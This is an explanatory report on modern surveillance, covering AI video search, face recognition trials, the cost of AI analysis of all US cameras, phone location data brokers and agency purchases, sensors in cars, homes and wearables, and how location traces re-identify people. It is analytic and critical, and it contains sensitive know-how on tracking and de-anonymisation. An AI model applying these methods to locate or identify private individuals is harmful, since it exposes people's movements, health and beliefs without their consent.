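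*Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* describes how real-time crime centers use video analytics software to monitor live feeds, search past footage and send alerts about unusual activity, such as movement in an empty park at 2:00 a.m. Chicago police have access to more than 32,000 linked cameras. Companies such as Fusus connect private cameras to the city's, so police can search footage from cameras they do not own. Recognizing behavior is the software's least reliable function, because a program that lacks context can confuse an assault with a bear hug.

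Until recently, an operator could search only for the categories that programmers had chosen. Vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, removed that limit. One type has two parts, one for images and one for text, and learns from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. Training adjusts both parts until a picture and its own caption get similar embeddings. The usual measure of similarity between an image embedding *u* and a text embedding *v* is

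similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

which is close to 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. To search stored footage for "a man carrying a violin case", the system embeds the phrase and ranks every stored image by this score. It needs to embed the footage only once, and after that each search takes a fraction of a second.

A second type of model takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. It is slower than comparing embeddings but better at details, so a system can use embeddings to find a few hundred candidates and then use this model to check them.

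In *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (ACLU, 2025), Stanley explains that an older program needed many labeled pictures of zebras to find one, while a vision-language model may need none because it has learned from text that a zebra resembles a striped horse. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026), quotes a Financial Times report on intelligence officers who search city video for two men handing over a bag, a person who has changed clothes several times in a day, or a recently repainted vehicle. "We are able to look for behaviour, not objects," said a European official whose country uses the technology.

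Field results are mixed. Stanley reports that when the trade publication IPVM tested one company's product, it got some "incredibly impressive" results and some "incredibly bad" ones. The models of early 2025 were particularly weak at counting and spatial relationships. Models have since improved, but a broad search still returns the closest matches, even if nobody in the footage fits the description.

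### Accuracy in the laboratory and on the street

Researchers usually report rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the first result shows the right person. In 2018 tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the best face recognition program failed in 0.2% of searches through 26.6 million photographs, compared with 4% in 2014. The best programs have since reached about 0.1%. Most of those photographs were posed. In NIST's 2017 tests on video of people who were not posing, the best software recognized 94.4% of passengers at a boarding gate, but between 36% and 87% of people in a sports venue, depending on where the camera was. Newer software does better, but bad light, steep angles and small faces still reduce accuracy.

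Matching people across cameras by body and clothing has a similar gap. The body results in the table come from CLIP-ReID, a 2023 method built on a vision-language model, and from a 2022 method by Gu and colleagues that trains software to ignore clothing. The gait results come from OpenGait, a 2023 comparison by Fan and colleagues. Later methods have raised several of these scores.

| Search by | Easier test | Harder test |
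|---|---|---|
| Face | 99.8% (mostly posed photographs) | 36% to 87% (sports venue video) |
| Body, same clothes | 95% (six cameras outside a supermarket) | 90% (15 campus cameras in changing weather and light) |
| Body, with or without a change of clothes | 100% (same clothes) | 55% (different clothes) |
| Gait | 98% (laboratory, normal walking) | 65% (39 cameras in a supermarket) |

The drop to 55% shows that software trained on bodies relies heavily on clothes. It can follow a person in a distinctive jacket through an afternoon but often loses them the next day, when they are dressed differently. Gait should help because it doesn't depend on the face and changes little from day to day. The Chinese company Watrix claimed 94% accuracy for its gait software in 2018. That is plausible for clean footage but well above the supermarket score.

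Searching for a person by written description is harder than searching with a photograph. In 2023, Jiang and Ye's method IRRA ranked a picture of the right person first in 73% of searches on a standard test with about 3,000 pictures. Many people in a city fit "man in a gray hoodie with a backpack", so a better model would not fully solve the problem.

Benchmarks also overstate the software's accuracy because the person being searched for is always in the collection. In a real search, that person may never have passed a camera. Errors also add up along a route, as in aerial tracking. If a system is 90% accurate at each new camera and its errors are independent, it follows someone past ten cameras without a mistake only 35% of the time. Designers reduce these errors by ruling out cameras that the person could not have reached in time.

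### Face recognition and linked cameras in use

British police provide the best field figures for live face recognition, which compares passing faces with a watchlist of wanted people. Researchers from the University of Essex observed London's Metropolitan Police during trials in 2018 and 2019 and could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested newer software by sending volunteers on a watchlist through real crowds. At one setting, the software recognized 89% of them and, with a watchlist of 10,000 faces, wrongly flagged about one passerby in 6,000.

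Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces and made 962 arrests. Ten of the 2,077 alerts were false. At the laboratory's rate of one in 6,000, there would have been about 500 false alerts. The main reason for the difference is that the force used a stricter threshold, at which the laboratory had found no false matches. Alerts were nearly always right, but the force cannot count the wanted people whom the stricter threshold missed. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, which is too few cases to measure a bias but enough to justify looking for one.

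Police stand next to the van and delete the face data of anyone who does not match, so the system does not produce a record of the crowd's movements. Fixed cameras could produce one if the police changed the deletion rules. London began a trial of cameras on street poles in Croydon in October 2025, and in January 2026 the government announced that it would increase the number of face recognition vans for forces in England and Wales from 10 to 50.

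New Orleans came closer to continuous recognition. A private nonprofit, Project NOLA, ran face recognition on more than 200 cameras and sent alerts to police officers' phones. The police chief paused the alerts in April 2025, shortly before the Washington Post reported on them. Because the nonprofit owned the system, much of it fell outside the city's rules on face recognition.

Doorbell cameras add footage from private homes. Amazon's Ring lets police ask residents near a crime for footage, and residents can refuse. In a 2026 Super Bowl advertisement, Ring showed a feature that searches neighbors' cameras for a lost dog. Many viewers objected that the same method could find a person, and Ring then dropped a planned connection with Flock. According to the encyclopedia article *Flock Safety*, the connection never launched and Ring sent no customer videos to Flock. Ring had also begun to offer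 face recognition that tells owners which familiar person is at the door. This requires the software to examine every visitor's face, including the faces of people who never agreed to it.

China has gone furthest in connecting cameras to government records. National programs called Skynet and Sharp Eyes link cameras in cities and villages to the police. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* describes a camera on a Shanghai lamp post that compares passing faces with a government database and alerts an officer when it finds a person of interest. In 2017 the police in Guiyang let a BBC reporter test their system. They added his photograph to the watchlist, he set off through the city, and officers stopped him seven minutes later. The police arranged this demonstration, with one target they knew was nearby. Chinese police do not publish the error counts needed for a comparison with London.

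### The cost of watching every American camera

Live face recognition checks faces against a list. Watching everyone would require software to describe what every camera records. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated the cost of doing this in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), an essay on Anthropic's refusal to let the US Department of War use its models for mass surveillance. Patel argues that much mass surveillance is already legal but has been impractical because there aren't enough people to watch the feeds.

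The estimate assumes 100 million cameras, one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and a price of $0.10 per million tokens. A token is the unit in which models process text and pictures.

- One camera produces 31,536,000 ÷ 10 = 3,153,600 frames a year.
- 100 million cameras produce about 315 trillion frames.
- One frame costs 1,000 × $0.10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0001.
- The total is about $31.5 billion a year, or $315 per camera.

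Patel rounds this to $30 billion. At Patel's price, software would process a week of video from 100 cameras for about $605, but it would examine only one frame every ten seconds. Human viewers would cost $840,000.

The market research firm IHS Markit estimated that the United States had 70 million surveillance cameras in 2018 and expected 85 million by 2021, so 100 million is a reasonable estimate for 2026. Most of them belong to shops, offices and households, and no agency can see them all. Analysis across a single city is more worrying, because processing video from the 32,000 cameras that Chicago's police can already access would cost about $10 million a year, roughly half a percent of the department's budget.

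Published prices for processing an image or video frame with AI differ by a factor of 32. Stanley cites the programmer Simon Willison, who calculated in December 2024 that describing 68,000 photographs with a Google model would cost $1.68, or about $0.000025 each. Stanley also puts the cost of analyzing video at about 10 cents an hour. A user in the 2026 forum thread *Gemini can now natively embed video, so I built sub-second video search* quoted Google's price for embedding video as $0.00079 a frame.

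| Price used | Cost per frame | Cost of 315 trillion frames |
|---|---|---|
| Willison's photographs | $0.000025 | $7.8 billion |
| Video at 10 cents an hour, one frame a second | $0.000028 | $8.8 billion |
| Patel's assumption | $0.0001 | $31.5 billion |
| Google's embedding price | $0.00079 | $249 billion |

The cheapest rows use far fewer tokens per picture than Patel does, about 260 in Willison's case, so they lose small details such as a distant face. Patel's price is a reasonable middle value for a rough description, but it covers only the model's input. Willison allowed for 100 tokens of description per photograph, which made up $1.02 of the $1.68 total. If output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, a common ratio, a 250-token description of each frame would double Patel's bill.

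The frame rate matters as much. A person takes about 21 seconds to walk through a 30-meter view, so the camera catches them twice. A car at 50 kilometers an hour crosses the same view in about two seconds, so the camera would catch it on only one pass in five. Catching nearly every car would take a frame every two seconds, at five times the cost. A cheap detector inside the camera can lower the cost by discarding frames in which nothing has changed. If nine frames in ten are empty, that saves 90%.

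Patel assumes that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold every year, which would reduce the bill to $3 billion after one year, $300 million after two and about $3 million by 2030. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found falls about that fast or faster, with the price of reaching a fixed test score dropping by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. However, the cheapest models have not become cheaper at that rate. Willison's price in 2024 was $0.0375 per million input tokens, less than half of what Patel assumed in 2026. Instead, models at the low end of the price range have improved.

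Hardware also limits how long the price can keep falling. If a suitable chip rents for $2 an hour, it has to process about six frames a second to pay for itself at Patel's present price, which is realistic. At the 2030 price, it would need to process about 56,000 frames, or 56 million tokens, a second. A general model with a similar token count per frame is unlikely to reach that speed on one chip in four years, though a small model built for the purpose might come closer.

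Patel's conclusion doesn't require such a steep fall in price. He suggests that by 2030 understanding everything the cameras see might cost less than remodeling the White House, a project of several hundred million dollars. The price would have to fall a hundredfold in four years, or a little more than threefold a year.

The biggest omission from this calculation is the difficulty of getting access to the cameras. For most of the 100 million, a government would need to get the owner's consent, buy access or obtain a legal order. Many of them record only to a device on site, so connecting them would require a visit.

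Sending and storing the pictures costs less than analyzing them with AI, but those costs would not fall as fast. At 100 kilobytes a frame, each camera would send about 26 gigabytes a month, which is easy for a home internet line but may be too much for a cellular plan. Keeping one month of frames from all the cameras would take about 2.6 million terabytes, which would cost around $630 million a year at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte per month. That is twice what Patel expects the AI processing to cost after two years. Keeping only the written descriptions would be far cheaper, but then nobody could check a description against the picture.

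Software errors add labor because people have to check false alarms. The cameras would produce 864 billion frames a day. If the software wrongly reported a wanted event in one frame out of a million, it would raise 864,000 false alarms a day. At ten seconds each, checking them would take 2,400 hours, or 300 people working eight-hour shifts. A national government could afford that, but only for one type of event and only at that error rate. At one error in 10,000 frames, the job would take 30,000 people.

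## Phones, cars and homes as sensors

To access every private camera, a government would have to deal with millions of owners. Phone locations are easier to get because companies already collect them from hundreds of millions of people. Data brokers, which collect and sell personal data, offer these locations in bulk.

### How a phone works out its position

Outdoors, a phone relies mainly on satellites. Each GPS satellite broadcasts its position and the time at which it sent the signal. The phone multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Because the phone's clock is imprecise, each measurement contains an error:

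measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × clock error)

The phone's clock error is the same for every satellite, so there are four unknowns, the phone's three coordinates and the clock error. The phone needs at least four satellites to solve for them. If it ignored a clock error of a millionth of a second, every distance would be wrong by 300 meters.

Satellite signals are weak indoors, where Wi-Fi is better for locating a phone. Every router broadcasts an identifier. The phone lists the routers in range with their signal strengths, and software looks them up in a database of router locations to estimate the phone's position. Bluetooth works over shorter distances, so a phone that detects a shop's beacon, a small transmitter, must be close to it. A phone company can also estimate a phone's position from the cell towers it connects to.

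| Signal | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Satellites | About 5 meters under open sky, more between tall buildings |
| Wi-Fi | Roughly 10 to 50 meters |
| Bluetooth beacon | A few meters to a few tens of meters |
| Cell towers | A few hundred meters in a city, several kilometers in the countryside |

### From an app to a government search

Suppose the woman who parked outside a clinic checks a weather app while she waits. She once let the app use her location so it could show a local forecast. The phone controls whether the app gets her location, but not what the app's owner does with it.

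Her location can leave the app in two ways. Many developers build in a software development kit, ready-made code from another company, which provides a feature or pays the developer for data. The kit can send her location straight to that company. Her location can also leave through real-time bidding, the automated auction that fills an advertising space in less than a second. The app sends out a bid request describing her and her phone, often with a location. Dozens or hundreds of advertising firms receive it, and even the losing bidders can keep the data. Google, which runs the largest exchange, says it doesn't include precise locations in bid requests.

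A phone's location record usually contains a time, coordinates and an advertising ID, a string of characters that Apple or Google assigns to each phone so that advertisers can recognize it across apps. The record doesn't include a name, but some data brokers sell lists that match advertising IDs to names.

A broker then combines records from many apps, using the advertising ID to link those from the same phone into a location trace. *In the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc. and Venntel, Inc*, a US Federal Trade Commission case, describes one large broker. Gravy Analytics claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices. It bought data from suppliers that had often bought it from others, and passed it to its subsidiary Venntel, which sold to government customers. Venntel replaced the advertising ID with its own number but also offered a tool to convert that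 number back to the advertising ID.

Brokers say the people in their data agreed to share it. One supplier gave Gravy Analytics an example of its consent screen, which began "Let's get you some cash" and asked users to share their location to find nearby offers. The screen did not mention data brokers or government buyers. The FTC alleged that Venntel had no process for checking whether people had agreed to government use of their data.

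The FTC also stated that the coordinates were precise to about one meter, enough to show which room a person was in. That claim is based on Gravy Analytics' requirement of at least five decimal places, and the fifth decimal place of latitude corresponds to about 1.1 meters. But a phone can report five decimal places for a position that is 30 meters wrong, so such records can often place someone in a building but rarely in a particular room.

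The last seller in the chain provides the search interface. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reports that Babel Street, which sells a tool called Locate X, bought its location data from Venntel. By the time an agent draws a shape around the clinic on a map, the woman's record may have passed through four or five companies.

A single app may be enough to make a phone traceable. In 2024, an investigator hired by Atlas, a company that helps people remove their data from brokers, got a trial account on Babel Street's Locate X. Krebs on Security (2024), a security news site that reviewed recordings of the searches, reports that the investigator found nearly 100,000 records of police officer Justyna Maloney's iPhone over several months. If that was six months, her phone was recorded about every two and a half minutes on average. Atlas found that the only app using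 her location was the one from the department store Macy's. Macy's says that it shares location data with a few partners and that it has no connection with Babel Street.

### The search tools

Locate X lets a customer draw a shape almost anywhere in the world, replay the movements of phones that entered and left it, and then follow a single phone. The data is delayed by a few days. The investigator traced a phone that went from a home in Alabama, where abortion is illegal, to a clinic in Tallahassee, Florida, and returned within hours. Babel Street said it sold only to governments and their contractors, but according to Atlas, a salesman accepted the investigator's vague plans for government work and said that "they don't actually check".

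Fog Reveal is a low-cost tool that local police use to search phone location data. An area search lists the phones in a place during a set time, and a device search returns the locations of a known phone. EFF obtained contracts showing that Fog Data Science usually charged $6,000 to $9,000 a year for 100 searches a month. In 2019 the California Highway Patrol paid $9,900 for a year of 600 searches a month, or about $1.38 per search if it used them all. A single device search can cover several months, far longer than police could afford to follow most people in person.

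Burke and Dearen (2022), in *How an obscure cellphone tracking tool provides police 'mass surveillance'*, found about 40 contracts for the tool, Fog, with nearly two dozen agencies. Kevin Metcalf, an Arkansas prosecutor, told them that Fog had helped lead police to the killer of Sydney Sutherland, a nurse, by showing which phones had been near hers. He argued that police couldn't wait for a warrant in such cases. In a Missouri murder inquiry, Fog led police to the victim's babysitter, who had nothing to do with the killing. The Maryland State Police let its subscription lapse because the tool hadn't helped solve any crimes.

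Webloc, sold by the Nebraska company Penlink, lets customers search up to three years of location records, receive an alert when a phone enters an area, or find phones that visited two places. *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, describes these functions using leaked sales documents and contracts. Roy Boyd, a Texas sheriff, said an analyst used Webloc to find six phones that had been at both an immigration checkpoint and a shop named on a receipt. Boyd did not say whether this led to an arrest.

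A 2021 sales document for Webloc claims that the product has data from 500 million devices. It gives the example of a phone in Abu Dhabi that was located 81 times by GPS and 110 times by Wi-Fi in five days. The document also shows age, gender and interests. Penlink told Citizen Lab that Webloc now holds only locations tied to device identifiers, from providers that obtain consent. It also said its customers use its tools to find kidnapped children and fight trafficking.

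In Fog's data, some phones appeared several hundred times a day and others only a few times. Citizen Lab argues that errors in most of the data don't matter for targeted surveillance, as long as the target's phone is in it. That is true for learning where someone usually sleeps, which takes many records, but not for placing a suspect at a crime scene, because a single wrong position can place an innocent person there.

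### Purchases by US agencies

The sums come from Resch, in *Surveillance for Sale*, and from Citizen Lab.

| Agency | Product or seller | Period | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Enforcement Administration | Venntel | 2018, soon canceled | $25,000 |
| Secret Service | Babel Street | 2019, 12 months | More than $600,000 |
| Customs and Border Protection (CBP) | Venntel | 2019 and 2020 | More than $2 million |
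| CBP | Babel Street | 2020 | Nearly $3 million |
| Iowa Air National Guard, 132d Wing | Locate X | One year | Just over $35,000 |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | Tangles, very likely with Webloc | 2022–2023 | $225,060 |
| ICE | Tangles and Webloc | September 2025–September 2026 | Up to $2.3 million |

Babel Street and Penlink also sell tools for searching social media, such as Penlink's Tangles, so spending on location data alone was lower than these sums. Among other military buyers, Special Operations Command bought Locate X for missions abroad. The Office of Naval Intelligence bought Webloc in 2021, and the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command bought it in 2022.

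Resch reports that the logs auditors examined for fiscal years 2019 and 2020 showed more than 55,000 searches of the data by the border agency, CBP, and more than 16,000 by the immigration agency, ICE. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, DHS OIG (2023), found that both agencies and the Secret Service had bought the data without the privacy assessments the law required. ICE said in January 2024 that it had stopped using such data, but it returned to it with the 2025 contract. 404 Media's *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples' Movements* describes an internal document showing that CBP used location data from the advertising industry. According to EFF, this was CBP's first acknowledgment that some of this data came from ad auctions.

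The FBI's spending on location data is unclear. Its 2022 contract for 5,000 Babel Street licenses, worth up to $27 million, was for social media search, and nothing published shows that it included location data. In 2023 its director, Christopher Wray, told Congress that the bureau was not then buying location data from internet advertising. In March 2026, a senator asked his successor, Kash Patel, to commit to not buying Americans' location data. FedScoop (2026) quotes Patel's reply that the FBI "uses all tools" and buys commercially available information. The Washington Times (2026) took this as an admission that the bureau buys location data, but Patel did not name a product or an amount. Courts have not settled whether agencies need a warrant for such purchases.

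Not every Penlink contract involves broker data. ScheerPost's *DHS Is Buying Access to Real Time Location Data* (2026) reports a $2.9 million contract, worth up to $8.3 million, that began on April 1, 2026, for a system called PLX. Citizen Lab describes PLX as software for wiretaps and for analyzing records from phone and internet companies, which are a different source from apps and ad auctions.

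### Cars

A connected car has a satellite receiver and a cellular link, so it can report its position even if the driver leaves their phone at home. In 2025 the FTC alleged that General Motors had collected some drivers' precise locations as often as every three seconds and sold the data. In December 2024 the magazine Der Spiegel and the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, revealed that a Volkswagen subsidiary had left data from about 800,000 electric cars exposed online, including precise positions for about 460,000 of them.

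Cars also record how people drive. In 2016 Enev and colleagues had 15 people drive the same car along a 50-mile loop around Seattle and recorded data from the pedals, steering and other sensors. After training on 90% of each person's driving, their software identified all 15 drivers from the remaining 10%, and it was highly accurate using the brake pedal data alone. A family car has fewer drivers to tell apart, but the test data came from the same drives as the training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the software would recognize someone a month later in different traffic.

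Even a car's speed can reveal its destination. In 2014 Gao and colleagues at Rutgers University tried to reconstruct hundreds of trips using only the starting point and the speed record, which some insurers collect. They matched stops and slow turns to a road map and came within 500 meters of the destination in 20% of trips. That accuracy is poor for a single trip, but a repeated commute gives the software many chances.

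### Meters, speakers and doorbells

A smart meter records a home's electricity use, usually every 15 or 30 minutes. In 2014 Beckel and colleagues analyzed half-hourly readings from 4,232 Irish households over a year and a half. Their software estimated characteristics such as employment and the number of residents, many of them with more than 70% accuracy. The readings came from ordinary meters in people's homes, so the result is close to real use. Even for those characteristics, though, up to 30% of the estimates were wrong, which makes them better suited to marketing than to evidence about one family.

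More frequent electricity readings reveal more about a household. Kleiminger and colleagues used readings taken every second to detect whether anyone was at home in five Swiss households, with more than 80% accuracy. But if someone is home 17 hours a day, a program that always answers "home" is right 71% of the time. In 2012, researchers in Germany used readings taken every two seconds to identify the film playing on a television from two five-minute stretches, because bright scenes used more power on the sets they tested. The method failed when other large appliances interfered, and most utilities don't collect readings that often.

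Smart speakers listen for a wake word and then send the next few seconds of sound to the manufacturer. In 2020 researchers at Northeastern University and Imperial College London played 125 hours of television shows to several models. The speakers activated by mistake between 1.5 and 19 times per 24 hours and recorded for up to 43 seconds. The team found no evidence of constant recording. Few homes have dialogue playing all day, so mistaken activations would usually be less frequent.

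Doorbell cameras record faces, voices and the times when people come and go. Encryption does not hide all of this. In 2017 Apthorpe and colleagues at Princeton University monitored the encrypted traffic of four home devices, including a camera, a speaker and a sleep monitor. They could tell when the camera detected motion and when the user went to bed, because the devices sent more data at those moments. They ran the tests in a laboratory, where they knew which device was sending.

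### Wearables

Watches and fitness bands record movement, heart rate and sleep, and many also record routes. Simple records have already served as evidence. In 2015, Richard Dabate of Connecticut told police that an intruder had shot his wife, Connie, but her Fitbit recorded her walking for about an hour after the time he gave. A jury convicted him of murder in 2022.

Other inferences need more analysis. In 2020 Mishra and colleagues at Stanford University looked back at smartwatch data from 32 people who had caught COVID-19 and found changes in heart rate, steps or sleep in 26 of them, usually before symptoms began. In daily life, alcohol, stress and other illnesses also raise the heart rate, so a watch would flag many people who did not have COVID-19.

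Data from a watch can also reveal what the wearer's hand is doing. In 2016 Wang and colleagues used the motion sensors in wearables to work out PINs that 20 adults typed on keypads, and got them right on the first try 80% of the time. An attacker would need the raw sensor data, and the watch would have to be on the typing hand.

### Wi-Fi as a sensor

Wi-Fi can detect people who carry no device. Bodies absorb and reflect radio waves, so a person moving through a room changes the signal between a router and a device such as a printer. Software learns which changes indicate movement. Comcast offers an optional motion detector that works this way, and its terms allow the company to pass the results to police in an investigation.

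Recognizing the person is harder, but researchers have done it. In 2025 Todt and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology recorded 197 people walking through a test area, using beamforming feedback, the reports that connected devices send so that a router can aim its signal. These reports are unencrypted, so anyone nearby with suitable equipment can record them. Their software identified the participants with almost 100% accuracy, compared with about 0.5% for guessing.

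Identifying someone in a busy café would be harder than that experiment, in which the software had already learned each participant's pattern and did not have to pick one person out of a crowd. Changing the room also reduces accuracy. Geng and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used Wi-Fi to estimate people's positions and poses. Their software's detection score was about 87 out of 100 in room layouts it had trained on and about 52 in new ones.

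### Why opting out fails

Some choices do make phones harder to track. Since April 2021, Apple has required apps to ask before tracking people by advertising ID. Atlas estimated that it could find about 80% of Android phones in the data it acquired, but only about 25% of iPhones. Since iPhones make up 55% of US phones, Atlas could still find about half of all US phones by these estimates, although some of its records were old.

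One signal can also replace another. If a phone's GPS position is missing, a software kit may be able to locate it from the names of nearby Wi-Fi routers, and a broker can estimate the city from the internet address. Someone who blocks every app still has to connect to cell towers to make a call.

A person whose own phone is missing from the data can still be located through someone else's device. Atlas could not conclusively find Scott Maloney's iPhone, but the phone of his wife, Justyna, led to the home they shared. If each iPhone independently has a 25% chance of being in the data, there is a 68% chance that at least one of a household's four iPhones is included (1 − 0.75⁴).

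Strangers' phones build Wi-Fi location databases by reporting the routers they pass, whether or not the routers' owners know. In a 2024 study, Rye and Levin at the University of Maryland queried Apple's database for a year and collected the locations of more than two billion routers. Some people take their routers with them when they move, so the researchers could follow them to a new address without any data from their phones.

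## How location records identify people and reveal habits

Data brokers usually sell location traces without names, but a trace can still identify a person because hardly anyone else goes to the same places at the same times.

### How few points single out one person

*Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) measured how distinctive people's movements are, using 15 months of phone company records on 1.5 million people. Each record gave the hour of a call or text and which of about 6,500 antennas handled it. A single record might place someone near the central station between 8 and 9 a.m. on March 3.

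The researchers drew a few points at random from one person's trace and counted how many of the 1.5 million traces contained all of them. If only that person's trace did, the person counted as unique. Two points singled out more than half of the people, and four singled out about 95%.

They then made the records coarser by merging neighboring antennas and lengthening the time windows. Uniqueness fell slowly, roughly as

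uniqueness ∝ coarseness^(−1/10)

where coarseness is the size of the area or time window that each point covers. By this rule, records ten times coarser would lower 95% to about 75%, and cutting uniqueness in half would take records about 1,000 times coarser. The second figure is an extrapolation, since the researchers tested a much narrower range.

Other kinds of records give similar results. The 2019 survey *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* reports that four card payments singled out 90% of shoppers. High-income people were 1.7 times as likely to be unique, perhaps because they used a wider variety of shops. People who leave fewer records are harder to single out. In *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, which used phone data from Shenzhen, China, four points singled out about 75% of frequent callers, and further points never raised the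 share much above 80%.

### Why real movement needs more points than a simple model predicts

Suppose a dataset contains N people, an observer knows k points about one of them, and a share q of the people matches each point. If the points are independent,

expected number of other people who match = N × q^k

If 1.5 million people were spread evenly over 6,500 antennas, the chance of another person matching a given point would be 1/6,500. An average of 0.036 other people would match two points from someone's record (1,500,000 ÷ 6,500²), so two points would make about 96% of people unique. In the real records, it took four points to make that share of people unique.

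Location points identify people more slowly than a model of evenly spread, independent points predicts. People crowd into the same places, so a point in a city center at noon rules out relatively few of them. The points are also correlated. Suppose a city has one million people and each antenna serves one person in 1,000 at any time. The model predicts one other match after two points. But if the points are a suburb at night and the business district on a weekday morning, and one in ten of the suburb's residents commutes to that district, about 100 people match (1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10). A Sunday trip to a distant village would rule out far more of them than a second weekday at the office.

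In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) simulated people's movements. The simulation overestimated how unique each person's location record was when it assigned people random places instead of realistic clusters of nearby ones.

The same researchers also measured how the size of a dataset affects the share of people who can be singled out. They used three months of phone records on one million people, at a resolution of about one square kilometer and one hour. Two points singled out 69% of the people, three points 93% and four points 98%. In their simulation of a country of 60 million, four points singled out 93%.

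Nobody has measured uniqueness in a dataset of 60 million, so the researchers also calculated a minimum. They proved that, under reasonable assumptions, the decline in uniqueness slows as a dataset grows, which means uniqueness can't drop below a straight line that continues the slope measured near one million people. At 60 million people, that minimum is 22% with four points and 87% with five.

### From a unique trace to a name

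A location trace can be unique to one person without including that person's name. *YJMob100K* describes a dataset of the movements of 100,000 phone users, published by a group in Japan. To hide more than the users' names, the group rounded locations to 500-meter squares and times to half hours, and kept the city and the dates secret.

In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025) worked out the city and dates that had been removed from a set of location traces. They compared the density of the traces with population maps of Japan's ten largest cities, and Nagoya was clearly the best match. They then looked for weekdays when people moved as they do on weekends. Only one stretch of the Japanese holiday calendar from 2015 to 2024 matched, starting on September 15, 2019. A sharp drop in activity four weeks later fell on the day Typhoon Hagibis struck. With the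 real places and dates restored, two points were enough to single out 97% of the users. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not go on to identify anyone by name.

Re-identification, which means attaching a name to a record from which names were removed, requires a second source that contains names. Home and work locations are the usual link between the two. Where a phone is at night and during working hours probably reveals its owner's address and employer, which directories, property records and company websites connect to names. If 500 people live in the home area and one in 5,000 city residents works for the same employer, the expected number of people in the area who work there is 0.1, so anyone who does is probably the only one. The true expected number would be somewhat higher, because people tend to live near their jobs.

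A home or workplace inferred from location records may be wrong. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (Wang, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) compared Shenzhen residents' phone locations with their recorded home addresses. The community where a phone appeared most often, out of 648 in the city, was the recorded home community for 71% of people. The comparison was a check that the two sets of records had been joined correctly. A method that used only nighttime locations would probably do better, but the result shows that the most visited place is often not the home.

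The share of people who can be singled out by their home and workplace depends mostly on how precise the locations are. *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* describes a study of US census data in which about 20 people shared a typical location, and home and workplace together singled out only 5% of people. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* reports that the two cell towers a person used most singled out up to 35% of a phone company's customers. In the Nagoya data, home and workplace singled out 68% of people, and adding the next most visited place raised that to 91%.

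Location records used to be much harder to link to names. In 2007 John Krumm took two weeks of GPS data from 172 drivers, estimated where each one lived and looked up the address in an online phone directory. He named about 5% of them. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) attributes the low rate to the technology of the time. Software often converted coordinates to the wrong address, and the directory had no listing for 43% of the addresses that drivers gave.

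### Whether uniqueness studies overstate the risk

Critics accept the measurements but doubt that they are a good guide to real attacks. Khaled El Emam, a specialist in the anonymization of health data, argued that people look unique only because the datasets are small. He estimated that four points would single out about 1% of people in a dataset of some 20 million.

Farzanehfar and colleagues replied that his method assumes that everyone in the larger dataset is either unique or has exactly one double. They tested it on their own data, where two points singled out 86% of a sample of 200,000 people. In a sample of 200,000 from a million, a person with one double looks unique unless the double is also in the sample, which happens one time in five. If u is the true share of unique people in the million, then

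0.86 = u + (1 − u) × 0.8

which gives u = 0.3. The researchers measured about 0.7. They also proved that this method always gives the lowest estimate consistent with the sample. Their own estimate depends on a simulation, but in the least favorable of 63 versions, four points still singled out 43% of 20 million people.

A stronger criticism is that uniqueness tests take their points from the person's own trace, so the points are always correct and the person is always in the data. A real observer may have the time slightly wrong, or the person may not be in the data. Suppose two people in a city fit everything the observer knows, and the dataset includes half of the city's phones. There is a 50% chance that exactly one of the two is in it. That person looks like a unique match but is the wrong one half the time, and the observer cannot detect the mistake from the data.

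*Towards matching user mobility traces in large-scale datasets* (2017) matches people between phone company records and public transport card records, each covering millions of people. For people who made three or four trips a day, the estimated success rate was about 17% after one week and 55% after four weeks. The rate rises quickly as more data is collected, and many location datasets cover months.

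Critics also point out that some famous re-identifications relied on careless anonymization. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* gives the example of New York taxi records, whose publishers disguised the taxi numbers so poorly that others could restore them. People could then trace celebrities' trips using photographs that showed which taxis they took.

Location traces have also identified people without any such mistake. In July 2021 The Pillar, a Catholic news site, reported that it had used commercial app data to link a phone that used a gay dating app to a senior official of the US bishops' conference, partly through his home and office. He resigned. The risk is highest for people whom someone already has a reason to look for, because their homes and workplaces are often easy to find. Naming everyone in a dataset is harder, and for years it took too much labor to be worthwhile.

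### What visits and meetings suggest

Once a location trace is linked to a named person, the places in it can suggest that person's health, religion or politics. A single visit is weak evidence. The Nagoya data included 500-meter squares containing hospitals, places of worship and political offices, but a square that size in a city also contains shops, homes and bus stops, and the phone may have been in any of them.

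Repeated visits are better evidence but still produce errors. Suppose 10,000 phones appear regularly on a block with a kidney clinic, and 200 of them belong to patients. A pattern of three four-hour visits a week might fit 160 of the patients. If it also fit 1% of the other 9,800 people, such as part-time workers, it would add 98 false matches. Software that labeled all 258 as kidney patients would be right 62% of the time. That might be good enough for an advertiser, but 98 people would have a false medical label without knowing it.

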